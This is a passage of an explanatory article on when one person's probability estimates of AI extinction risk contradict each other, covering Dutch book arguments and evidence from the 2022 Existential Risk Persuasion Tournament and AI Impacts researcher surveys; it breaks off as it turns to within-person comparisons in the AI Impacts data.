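# Contradictions within one person's probability estimates of AI risk

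## When do one person's probabilities contradict each other?

Over the past decade or so, researchers have asked AI scientists, forecasters and members of the public how likely it is that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, with human extinction as the extreme case. People answer in percentages, and many answer several related questions in one sitting, such as the risk from AI and the risk from all causes, the risk by one date and by a later one, or the risk if some technology arrives and the risk overall. Probability theory allows almost any answer to a single question, but it limits how the answers can relate to one another, so some sets of answers cannot all be right. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability and *incoherent* if it breaks at least one of them.

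Suppose a hypothetical respondent gives a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, a 4% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and an 8% chance of extinction from AI by 2050. Someone could hold any one of these opinions on its own, but any two of them contradict each other.

The respondent's 6% for extinction by AI by 2100 contradicts the 4% for extinction from any cause by 2100, because the second includes the first. For both to be right, extinction from causes other than AI (pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids) would need a probability of minus 2%. The 8% for extinction by AI by 2050 contradicts the 6% because extinction by 2050 also counts as extinction by 2100. Extinction by AI between 2050 and 2100 would again need a probability of minus 2%. The 8% and the 4% contradict each other for both reasons and are the furthest apart. Almost any three estimates would be coherent here as long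 as they never fell from AI by 2050, to AI by 2100, to any cause by 2100, but the respondent's fall at both steps.

### Four rules

The clash between 6% and 4% breaks the *subset rule*: an event cannot be more probable than a wider event that includes it.

P(A) ≤ P(B), if A cannot happen without B happening

The rule follows from the three axioms of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives in their usual form: probabilities run from 0 to 1, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probabilities of incompatible events add up. Someone who gives 3% to extinction from AI and 1% to extinction from anything else must give 4% to extinction from any cause to be consistent. The probability of extinction from other causes can't be negative, so the total can't be below 3%.

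This kind of contradiction arises only when one event includes the other. Many surveys ask about *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person may give 10% to existential catastrophe from AI and 4% to extinction from any cause without contradiction, since humanity might survive under a permanent AI-run tyranny. Giving 3% to existential catastrophe from AI and 5% to extinction from AI would be a contradiction, because the first event includes the second and so can't be less likely.

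The *horizon rule* is the subset rule applied to dates. The probability that something happens by a later date cannot be lower than the probability that it happens by an earlier one.

P(E by the earlier date) ≤ P(E by the later date)

A person who gives extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2050 and a 7% chance by 2100 is giving it a 4% chance between 2050 and 2100, because "by 2100" includes the years before 2050. A 5% risk before 2050 and a 3% risk between 2050 and 2100 are compatible, because the two periods don't overlap. Together they make an 8% risk by 2100.

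The other two rules involve conditional probabilities. The conditional probability P(B | A) is the probability that B is true, supposing that A is true. By the *chain rule*, the probability that several steps all occur is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it.

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that *high-level machine intelligence*, the surveys' term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will arrive by 2100. They give a 40% chance that it escapes human control if it arrives, and a 25% chance that it then kills everyone if it escapes. Their probability for the whole sequence must be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%, so an answer of 8% would be incoherent. They could coherently give 8% for extinction from AI *by any route*, because AI might cause extinction in a way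 that skips one of the steps, such as a weaker system helping a terrorist to design a virus. That probability must be at least 5%, however, so an answer of 2% would be incoherent.

Under the *law of total probability*, an unconditional probability is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probabilities of the conditions.

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

Suppose a person gives extinction from any cause by 2100 a 12% chance if high-level machine intelligence arrives by then and a 2% chance if it does not. If they also give its arrival a 50% chance, their overall probability of extinction must be 7%. Even if they have never stated a probability for its arrival, their overall probability must lie between 2% and 12%, because it is a weighted average of the two conditional estimates. An overall estimate of 15% would therefore contradict the conditional estimates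 whatever the chance of arrival. An overall estimate of 3% would fit them only if the person gave arrival a 10% chance, so it contradicts the 50% estimate.

### What a bookmaker could do with 6% and 4%

It takes hardly any theory to show that breaking the subset or horizon rule is a mistake, because anyone who understands the two questions can see that the answers contradict each other. The chain rule and the law of total probability are less obvious, and a reader may reasonably wonder why personal beliefs should obey arithmetic at all.

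Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently found an answer in the late 1920s. According to Gillies's textbook chapter *The subjective theory*, Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 but died at 26, before it was published, and de Finetti published first, in 1930. Both measured a person's belief in an event by the price at which that person would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A price of $6 corresponds to a belief of 6%. In Gillies's version, the person must name the price before learning whether they will be buying or selling, so they gain nothing by overstating or understating it.

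De Finetti, whose best-known early account is *La prévision* (1937), gave the word "coherent" its technical meaning here. A person's prices are coherent if nobody can pick a set of bets at those prices on which the person loses whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

The hypothetical respondent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A bookmaker sells the respondent a $6 ticket that pays $100 if AI causes extinction by 2100, and buys from the respondent a $4 ticket that pays $100 if anything causes extinction by 2100. Both prices are fair by the respondent's own estimates of 6% and 4%.

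| By 2100 | AI ticket, bought for $6 | Any-cause ticket, sold for $4 | Respondent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | +$94 | −$96 | −$2 |
| Something else causes extinction | −$6 | −$96 | −$102 |
| No extinction | −$6 | +$4 | −$2 |

The respondent loses at least $2 in every possible future, and the bookmaker needs to know nothing about AI to bring this about.

The same trick works against estimates that break the chain rule, using a bet that is called off if its condition fails. The person in the earlier example thinks high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely and, if it arrives, gives the remaining two steps together 10% (0.4 × 0.25), yet puts the whole sequence at 8% instead of 5%. The bookmaker sells this person a $100 ticket on the whole sequence for $8, then buys two tickets from the person. One costs $10 and pays $100 if the machines arrive, escape control and kill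 everyone, but the person refunds the $10 if they never arrive. The other costs $5 and pays $10 if the machines arrive. The person starts out $7 ahead. If the machines arrive, the two $100 tickets cancel out and the person owes $10 on the small one. If they don't arrive, the person refunds $10. Either way the person loses $3, which is the gap between 8% and 5% on a $100 stake.

Ramsey and de Finetti's theorem is that a person's betting prices rule out a sure loss if and only if they satisfy the probability axioms. The "if" matters because, if coherent prices also left people open to sure losses, the threat of such losses would give nobody a reason to be coherent.

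### "But I wouldn't take that bet"

The main reply is that people need not be willing to bet at the numbers they state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that a person can always avoid the loss by declining the bets, and that most people will never meet a bookmaker who knows their opinions and wants to exploit them. Hájek adds in *Dutch Book Arguments*, a survey of the objections, that a person's belief and betting price can differ for good reasons, for instance when nobody could verify the event.

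Extinction is a poor subject for a bet because a payout is worthless once everyone is dead. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely might still sensibly refuse to pay even a dollar for a ticket that pays out if it happens.

People have still bet on the end of the world. Caplan (2017), an economist who considers the danger fanciful, paid the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Caplan paid in advance so that Yudkowsky could use the money before any catastrophe. But the terms are weak evidence of what either man believes, because the break-even probability depends heavily on interest rates. Ignoring the risk of default, Yudkowsky breaks even at a 50% chance of doom if money earns no interest above inflation, at about 35% if it earns 2% a year, and at roughly zero if it earns 5.5%. Caplan called it mainly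 a bet on interest rates, and said he would have taken the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings either way. He could therefore accept the same odds on AI ending the world and on any cause ending it without thinking the two equally likely. Yudkowsky commented that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two large bets the year before and was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's unbroken winning record to help humanity.

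In the second such bet, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), another pessimist took $250 against $500 with the same 2030 deadline. The ratio is unchanged, but with under four years to run and 2% interest, the pessimist now needs a chance of doom of at least about 46% to break even. Caplan also remarks that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the time left, so stated probabilities and financial behaviour do not match.

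Another objection is that the respondent gains at least $2 whatever happens if the bookmaker swaps sides, selling the any-cause ticket for $4 and buying the AI ticket for $6. Hájek calls this a Czech book. If a possible sure loss were a reason to be coherent, a possible sure gain would seem to be a reason to be incoherent. Hájek answers this objection by letting people accept bets that are better than fair. Coherent people can then make sure gains too, and only incoherent people remain open to sure losses.

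Most defenders of the argument no longer think that money is the point. Ramsey was already worried that the choices of a person who breaks the rules would depend on how the options were presented. The lost $2 shows that the respondent has put two prices on what is partly the same thing. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, goes further and separates the argument from preferences. On this view, a belief of two-thirds *sanctions* a bet at two to one as fair, meaning that it would justify judging the bet fair, whether or not the person wants to bet. If one set of beliefs sanctions bets that together must lose, the fault lies in the beliefs. Christensen imagines a creature with opinions but no desires, which thinks some event P more likely than "P or Q". It could never lose money, but surely something would still be wrong with it. If P is extinction from AI and Q is extinction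 from anything else, the creature's beliefs contradict each other in the same way as the respondent's.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It describes an imaginary double of the reluctant bettor who has the same beliefs but wants only more money. The bettor refuses bets because of what they want, and a person's wants don't affect whether their beliefs are reasonable. So if the double's beliefs are defective, the bettor's are too.

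These repairs have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Christensen has eliminated preferences, since whether a bet is fair depends on how a person values the outcomes as well as on what they believe. It also doubts that every incoherence is irrational. A person who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem was proved may sensibly be less than certain of it, yet this makes them incoherent on some versions of the axioms, which require probability 1 for necessary truths. Nobody could remove every inconsistency of that sort, and trying would waste a lifetime. Hájek raises a difficulty for the chain rule in particular, because a conditional belief may not match the price of a bet that is called off if the condition fails. A person may think that if they were being spied on, they would probably never find out, since spies are careful. But a bet on finding out, called off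 if there was no spying, is an excellent one to hold, because it can be settled only once the spying has been discovered, and then the person wins.

These objections do little to justify the respondent's estimates. They are strongest where coherence would require superhuman logic or where a price is a poor guide to belief. It takes little logic to see that extinction from AI is a kind of extinction, and the subset rule holds whether or not anyone bets. The case for the chain rule and the law of total probability relies more on the betting argument, so the gaps in that argument matter more there. De Finetti himself later stopped using betting to measure belief and turned to scoring rules, which grade forecasts for accuracy. These rules lead to a separate argument, that an incoherent set of probabilities always scores worse than some coherent set.

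### What incoherence is easy to mistake for

The rules apply to what a person believes at one time, so changing one's mind doesn't break them. Suppose the respondent had said 6% for AI in March, read something reassuring in May, and said 4% for all causes in June. By June the figure for AI might well have been 2%. Two answers from different rounds of a study, weeks apart, are therefore weak evidence of incoherence. Philosophers debate how beliefs ought to change as evidence comes in, and there is a betting argument for one strict rule of revision, but Hájek reports that it has persuaded fewer people than the argument about beliefs held at the same moment.

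Two people can also disagree with each other without either contradicting himself. In the forum post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one bettor puts doom at about 90% if artificial general intelligence arrives, and expects it to arrive within five years. The other guesses that the yearly risk of human extinction is one in ten million. At least one of them is badly wrong, but neither has contradicted himself. Under Ramsey and de Finetti's theory, reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different degrees of belief, so long as each person's own set is coherent.

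Probabilities that don't contradict each other can still be wrong. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events to which they give 10% happens. Someone who gives extinction from AI 90% by 2050 and 95% by 2100, and extinction from any cause 97% by 2100, has obeyed the subset and horizon rules but may still be badly miscalibrated. Coherence can't replace knowledge of the subject. De Finetti used to have students set prices on Italian football matches, and invited the porter to join in. According to Gillies, the porter nearly always did best, because he knew more about football.

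Finally, a person can give the same probability for two dates without contradiction. Someone who gives 6% to extinction from AI both by 2050 and by 2100 leaves no probability for the second half of the century. Taken literally, that view is odd but not absurd, since the person may expect powerful AI before 2050 and think that whoever survives its arrival is safe. More often, the person is probably rounding. Rounding can turn 5.8% and 6.3% into 6% and 6%, but it cannot put two coherent answers in the wrong order if the person rounds both the same way. The same applies to equal probabilities for extinction from AI and from all causes, which leave no probability for extinction from anything else.

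### Two answers from one person

People can disagree without anyone being incoherent, so it matters whose answers we compare. Hájek reports that Christensen illustrates this with a married couple. Suppose the husband gives 6% to extinction from AI and 9% to extinction from any cause, while the wife gives 2% and 4%. A bookmaker sells the husband a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes extinction, for $6, and buys from the wife a ticket that pays $100 if anything does, for $4. The couple then loses at least $2 between them whatever happens. Each spouse is coherent, and the sure loss comes from combining his answer with hers.

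Some surveys make a *between-group comparison*, which compares different respondents' answers to different questions. Suppose a pollster asks a thousand people about extinction from AI and a different thousand about extinction from any cause, and the averages come out at 6% and 4%. No one has contradicted themselves, because no one answered both questions. But if the pollster assigned people to the questions at random and the gap is too large to be explained by chance, at least some of them would presumably have given a higher number for AI than for any cause if asked each question separately. If everyone rated AI no higher than all causes, the average for AI couldn't be higher either. The comparison doesn't show who those people are, how many there are, or whether they would have kept their answers if they had seen both questions together.

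A *within-person comparison* compares two answers from the same respondent, and it is the only way to show that a person is incoherent. It requires individual answers because published medians, the middle answers in a group, can hide incoherence or make it appear where there is none.

Group medians can hide a contradiction in one person's answers or suggest one that nobody's answers contain. Suppose three people estimate the risk from AI and the risk from all causes at 6% and 4%, 1% and 5%, and 2% and 10%. The first person is incoherent, because the risk from AI can't exceed the risk from all causes, but the medians of 2% and 5% are coherent. Now suppose three other people estimate the probability of the first step in a two-step chain, and of the second step given the first, at 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 50% and 50%. They all multiply correctly and put the whole chain at 9%, 9% and 25%.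 The medians are 50% for each step and 9% for the chain, which would be incoherent if one person gave them, because 50% times 50% is 25%.

If the same people answered both questions and the median for AI is higher than the median for all causes, at least one person must have broken the subset rule.

Most people who answer such questions belong to one of three groups. AI researchers, whom survey teams often find through papers at large machine-learning conferences, know the technology, but many have never had to put a percentage on an event decades away. *Superforecasters*, people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, have had plenty of practice with percentages, but mainly on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Members of the public, usually recruited through polling panels, mostly lack both the technical knowledge and the practice, and for many of them the survey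 is probably the first time anyone has asked them to put a number on the chance of human extinction.

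## Do people give AI a higher risk of extinction than all causes together?

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, each group's median risk of extinction from AI was well below its median for all causes together. The tournament is the best evidence on this question, and its participants estimated both risks. Some individuals may still have given AI the higher number. Nobody seems to have published a count of them, although the individual answers have been public since at least 2024.

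### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and similar dangers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that there were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the 80 and 89 are probably swapped.

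Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the procedure in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). In the first stage, each person forecast without seeing anyone else's numbers. In the second, the organisers put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, and everyone could revise their forecasts. In the third, they merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and in the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. People wrote down their reasons at every stage, more than five million words in total. Everyone had to answer the core questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions.

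The participants therefore had months to notice that two of their answers clashed, but no financial reason to look. Forecasts for 2100 can't be graded in time to pay the forecasters, so for dates after 2030 the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, in which each person also predicted the answers of the other superforecasters and experts, and the most accurate predictions scored highest. It also gave prizes for well-argued reasons. A participant could do well on both while putting the risk of extinction at 6% from AI and 4% from all causes together.

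According to Hadshar, the AI question asked how likely AI was to cause humanity's extinction, or a fall in the world population to under 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The question about all causes used the same threshold and dates. The institute asked it separately instead of adding up people's answers about AI, nuclear war and other causes, so forecasters could contradict themselves. The threshold is slightly looser than the usual meaning of extinction, but it is the same in both questions, so the subset rule applies exactly. The rule also applies however broadly a forecaster understood "cause". If an AI system starts a nuclear war, one forecaster might blame the AI and another the weapons, but the war belongs in the total either way.

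### The medians for 2100

The institute also ran a separate survey of the public, or at least of 912 college graduates.

| Median answer for 2100 | Extinction from AI | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1% |
| Experts | 3% (AI experts only) | 6% (experts in all fields) |
| Public | 2% | 5% |

The superforecasters' medians are in the right order for 2030 and 2050 too, with AI making up an even smaller share of the total.

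The experts' row is only weak evidence of consistency, because the 3% comes from 29 AI experts and the 6% from experts in every field, most of whom did not contribute to the 3%. The AI experts' own estimate for all causes could have been 2%, below their 3% for AI, and this table would not show it. The figures for AI and for all causes are also easy to confuse. Karger gives them correctly early in the interview but later recalls the totals, 6% and 1%, as the estimates for AI.

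The superforecasters' median for the total risk was 1%, which is 0.62 percentage points above their median for AI. According to Hadshar, their medians for the other dangers were 0.074% for nuclear war, about 0.012% for pathogens and 0.0043% for natural causes such as asteroids, which add up to 0.09%. Medians don't have to add up, and the list leaves out some dangers, but the size of the gap suggests that many superforecasters estimated the total intuitively. People who do that can break the subset rule, which is impossible for anyone who gets the total by adding up the parts.

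The public's median for extinction from any cause stayed above its median for extinction from AI when the institute changed the format of the questions, though both medians changed greatly. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". According to the tournament's report, the new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

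Answers across the two formats contradict each other, because the 2% for AI in the first survey is 300,000 times the 1 in 15 million for all causes in the second. If the same people answered both surveys, at least one of them, and probably a great many, gave AI a higher number in the first than they gave all causes together in the second. Few of them can have learned anything between the surveys that would justify such a large drop, so the format must have changed their answers. A fair test of the subset rule therefore has to compare answers in the same format.

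### How much incoherence can orderly medians hide?

Nearly any amount. The medians of these five invented forecasters are the same as the superforecasters', 0.38% for AI and 1% for all causes:

| Forecaster | Extinction from AI | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| B | 0.38% | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 1% |
| D | 20% | 8% |
| E | 0.01% | 30% |

Only E's estimates are coherent. The other four people give AI a higher risk of extinction than all causes together. The group's median for all causes is still no lower than its median for AI, because E worries a great deal about something other than AI and so gives a large total.

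The medians guarantee only that at least one of the five forecasters is coherent. At least three must have given AI 0.38% or less, and at least three must have given all causes 1% or more. With only five people, at least one must have done both, and that person obeys the subset rule. The same argument guarantees only one coherent person in a group of 89. Real superforecasters are surely more consistent than this, but showing it requires their individual answers.

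### The individual answers

Those answers are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a public archive of the tournament's data and code. It contains the forecasts under anonymous user IDs, lists of the IDs that belong to superforecasters and to experts in each field, the full text of the questions, and the answers from the public surveys. Anyone could count how often a person's answer for AI is larger than the same person's answer for all causes.

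Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, came close to doing this. Grilo went through the individual answers for 2100, 163 of them for AI and 157 for all causes, but wanted to know how widely people disagreed and so treated each question separately. The results are in risk per year. Converted back into probabilities for the whole period to 2100, and leaving out answers of exactly zero, they are roughly as follows:

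| Position in the ranking | Extinction from AI | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile (5% of answers are lower) | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Median | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 95th percentile | 37% | 49% |
| Highest | 92% | 96% |

(These medians are higher than the superforecasters' because they include the experts.)

If everyone answered both questions and obeyed the subset rule, the AI figure could not exceed the total at any position in the ranking. It doesn't at these five, so the table does not prove that anyone was incoherent. It doesn't prove that anyone was coherent either, because the invented forecasters pass the same test. In order, their AI answers are 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.38%, 5% and 20%, and their totals are 0.05%, 0.2%, 1%, 8% and 30%, so the AI answer is lower at every position.

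One of Grilo's results gives some information about how each person's two answers relate. The geometric mean, which is the average taken on a logarithmic scale, is 40% as high for AI as for all causes. When the same people answer both questions, the ratio between the two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios. So the average forecaster, in this sense, gave AI about 40% of the total risk, which is well below the 100% limit. This is approximate, because a few people answered only one of the questions. However, a few people who think AI is nearly harmless can greatly lower such an average. If 10 forecasters out of 150 gave AI a ten-thousandth of their total, the other 140 would have to average about 73%, and many of them could be over 100%.

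Grilo was most surprised by the answers of exactly zero. Seven people gave zero for AI and five gave zero for all causes, and nearly all were superforecasters. Grilo supposed they only meant that the risk was astronomically low, but left their zeros out of the averages as nonsensical because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive.

A count of contradictions should include the people who answered zero. Someone who gives AI a zero chance of causing extinction cannot break the subset rule, because no total can be lower than zero. Someone who gives zero for *all* causes breaks the rule with any answer for AI above zero. So if everyone in a group answered both questions and nobody broke the rule, the group must have at least as many zeros for AI as for the total. The tournament's participants meet this condition, with seven zeros for AI and five for the total, and so do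 the superforecasters alone, with six and five.

A full count would also need to account for when people gave each answer, because they could revise one and leave the other alone. Someone who raised their figure for AI in September but left their total from July unchanged might look incoherent when they had only forgotten to update it. Dropouts add to this problem. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, which would leave about 111 of the original 169 people. Grilo's 157 and 163 answers must therefore include some from people who left part-way through.

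This problem is manageable because the archive records the stage and date of each forecast, so a count of contradictions could be limited to pairs of answers from the same stage. The institute also reports that few people changed their minds during the tournament, in which case forgotten updates should produce few false contradictions. The institute sent out the public survey in three parts, so a count of the public's contradictions would first have to establish that the same people answered both questions.

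The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two outside evaluations of the tournament's report in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) then presented the results in a journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, which focused mostly on why neither side persuaded the other. None of these publications seems to report how many forecasters broke the subset rule.

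### Who is most likely to break the rule?

The people who give AI a higher risk of extinction than all causes together are probably those who think AI accounts for most of the danger, because their margin for error is the probability they give to other causes. Someone who really puts AI at 9% and the total at 10% could contradict themselves by getting each answer wrong by one percentage point. Someone who really puts AI at 0.1% and the total at 1% would have to get one of the numbers wrong by a factor of ten.

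Slips of that size are to be expected. *Judgment noise* is random variation in the number a person gives, unrelated to the content of the question, so that someone who says 10% on Monday might have said 7% on Tuesday. Suppose that noise multiplies or divides each answer by a random factor, that the factor is below 1.5 about two-thirds of the time, and that it affects the two answers independently. On a bell curve for the logarithm of the factor, the chance of a contradiction then depends only on how much of the total the person really attributes to AI:

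| AI's share of the person's total | Chance that the answers break the subset rule |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 38% (as in the superforecasters' medians) | 5% |
| 60% | 19% |
| 90% | 43% |

The factor of 1.5 is only a guess, and a different factor would change the percentages but not their order. Under this model, the chance that a person gives AI the higher number never goes above 50%, even if they think only AI could cause extinction. If well over half of a group gave AI the higher number, this kind of noise could not be the whole explanation.

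People with very high estimates for AI also can't put the total much higher, because probabilities stop at 100%. The forecaster who gave AI 92% had to put the total between 92% and 100% to be consistent.

All this suggests that a count would find more contradictions among the tournament's experts than among its superforecasters. The AI experts' median for AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also came disproportionately from the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as the greatest threat to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the report quoted by another commenter on the announcement. Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts.

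But there are reasons to expect a smaller difference. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear threats, which widens their margin. Noise that pushes both of a person's answers in the same direction also causes fewer contradictions than the table assumes. The superforecasters' practice with percentages may well make their answers less noisy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they were no more accurate overall than the experts on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but their answers could still be more consistent.

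### Other places to look

Outside the tournament, surveys that asked the same people for both numbers are hard to find as of 2026. A few individuals have published both. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI and one in six from all causes. These estimates are coherent because the AI figure is lower, at 60% of the total.

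*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats Ord's total as a probability of human extinction by 2100, which is a narrower event with an earlier deadline than the one Ord estimated. Relabelling both of Ord's numbers this way keeps his figure for AI below his total. But relabelling only the 10% for AI, and then comparing it with somebody's total for extinction itself, could easily make it look as if someone had contradicted themselves when nobody had.

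The same paper gives more recent figures from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In March 2026, the mean estimate there was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. AI's share is again about 60%, a level at which the noise model predicts a fair number of contradictions. But these figures are averages across users, who choose which questions to answer, so the figures don't show whether any one user broke the rule.

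Public polls mostly offer words instead of percentages, and their questions often don't match. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 34% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that humanity would go extinct within 100 years, while 44% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race, a question with no time limit. At least a tenth of the sample therefore rated the end of the human race by AI as likely, but not extinction within 100 years. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction in 300 years could coherently give both answers.

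People whose estimates of AI risk leave the least room for other causes may never have been asked for the total risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. To be consistent, anyone who gives AI 70% must put the total risk of those outcomes between 70% and 100%, so AI must account for at least 70% of that total. Kestin and Soares list questions about the probability, people's confidence in it and the priority of AI risk as a global problem, but none about the risk from all causes.

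Such a question would have needed careful wording. The 70% applied only if AI development went ahead unimpeded, so an attendee who expected governments to stop it could have given a much lower overall chance of catastrophe from any cause without contradicting themselves.

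## Do surveys of AI researchers show contradictions within one person?

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, about 200 AI researchers contradicted themselves about when AI would reach various milestones. Nobody seems to have counted the contradictions about how dangerous AI would be, but the published percentages imply that at least 130 or so people in the survey gave two estimates of the chance of catastrophe that conflict on the most natural reading of the questions. The survey's best-known oddity is that the median risk from losing control of AI was higher than the median risk from AI in general. Those medians come from different people answering different questions, so they can't show that any one person was incoherent.

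### Who answered what

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2022 round went to about 4,300 researchers, chosen at random from those who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. For 2023 the team widened the pool to six publication venues and offered about 20,000 people $50 each, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients could not have known that the survey asked about catastrophe until they opened it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI safety researchers were probably still more likely to take part, because many already knew about the survey, but they made up only a small share of respondents. The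 FAQ lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", and they seem not to have appeared.

The software gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. On some topics, it also randomly chose one of several wordings so that the team could see how much the wording mattered.

Two of the questions concern catastrophe. The first went to everyone. It told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second came at the end, and gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" a particular cause. There were two versions of the cause in 2022 and three in 2023, and nobody saw more than one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in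 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these results:

| Cause of the catastrophe | People, 2022 | Median (mean), 2022 | People, 2023 | Median (mean), 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% (15.7%) | 1,321 | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 162 | 10% (20.5%) | 661 | 10% (19.4%) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | – | – | 655 | 5% (14.4%) |

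### Why did loss of control get the higher number?

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. A dictator could also cause one using an AI system that does exactly what it is told. By the subset rule, then, nobody can coherently give 10% to catastrophe from loss of control and 5% to catastrophe from AI in general. The medians have this pattern in both years.

In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace described the median for loss of control as "weirdly more" than the median for AI in general. Grace suggested this might just be because different people got the two questions and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The group's page on the 2022 survey also notes that different people's answers don't logically have to be consistent with each other. But it mentions a second possible reason, the representativeness heuristic,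 which is the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture. Some readers online have gone further and called the gap a conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating two things together (humans lose control of AI, and this causes a catastrophe) as more likely than one of them alone.

Grace is right that the medians exaggerate the difference. People mostly answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group says 10% or more. In 2023, 47% of the people asked the general question answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked the loss-of-control question, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

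However, chance is a weaker explanation for the gap in 2023 than in 2022. In 2022 the two means differed by 4.8 percentage points, and with such small groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. The 2023 gap was smaller, at 3.2 points, but the groups were four to nine times larger, and chance would produce it less than one time in a hundred. (Both probabilities are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.) So the loss-of-control wording probably raised the answers. If it did, at least some of these researchers would presumably have given loss of control the higher number had they been asked each question separately, though nobody can tell which ones.

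In its FAQ, AI Impacts infers one group's answers from another's. It argues that if some researchers put the risk at 5% or more within 100 years, then researchers as a whole must put the risk over all time at 5% or more. By the same logic, a median of 10% for loss of control should mean a median of at least 10% for AI in general, but the people who were asked the general question gave a median of 5%. The inference works only if researchers' answers obey the subset rule, and the loss-of-control result is evidence that they don't always.

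The survey's forecasts of when AI will outperform people contain a much larger clash of the same kind. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that one group forecast when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another forecast when they could do the same for every *occupation*. Occupations seem to be made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task, or shortly afterwards at most. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Here, too, no individual answered both questions. Also, only the people forecasting tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only those forecasting occupations had first worked through particular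 jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

### Two answers from the same people

Nearly everyone answered both the "extremely bad" question and one version of the catastrophe question, so the same person's answers to the two can be compared. They gave both answers in a single short session, so few can have changed their minds in between.

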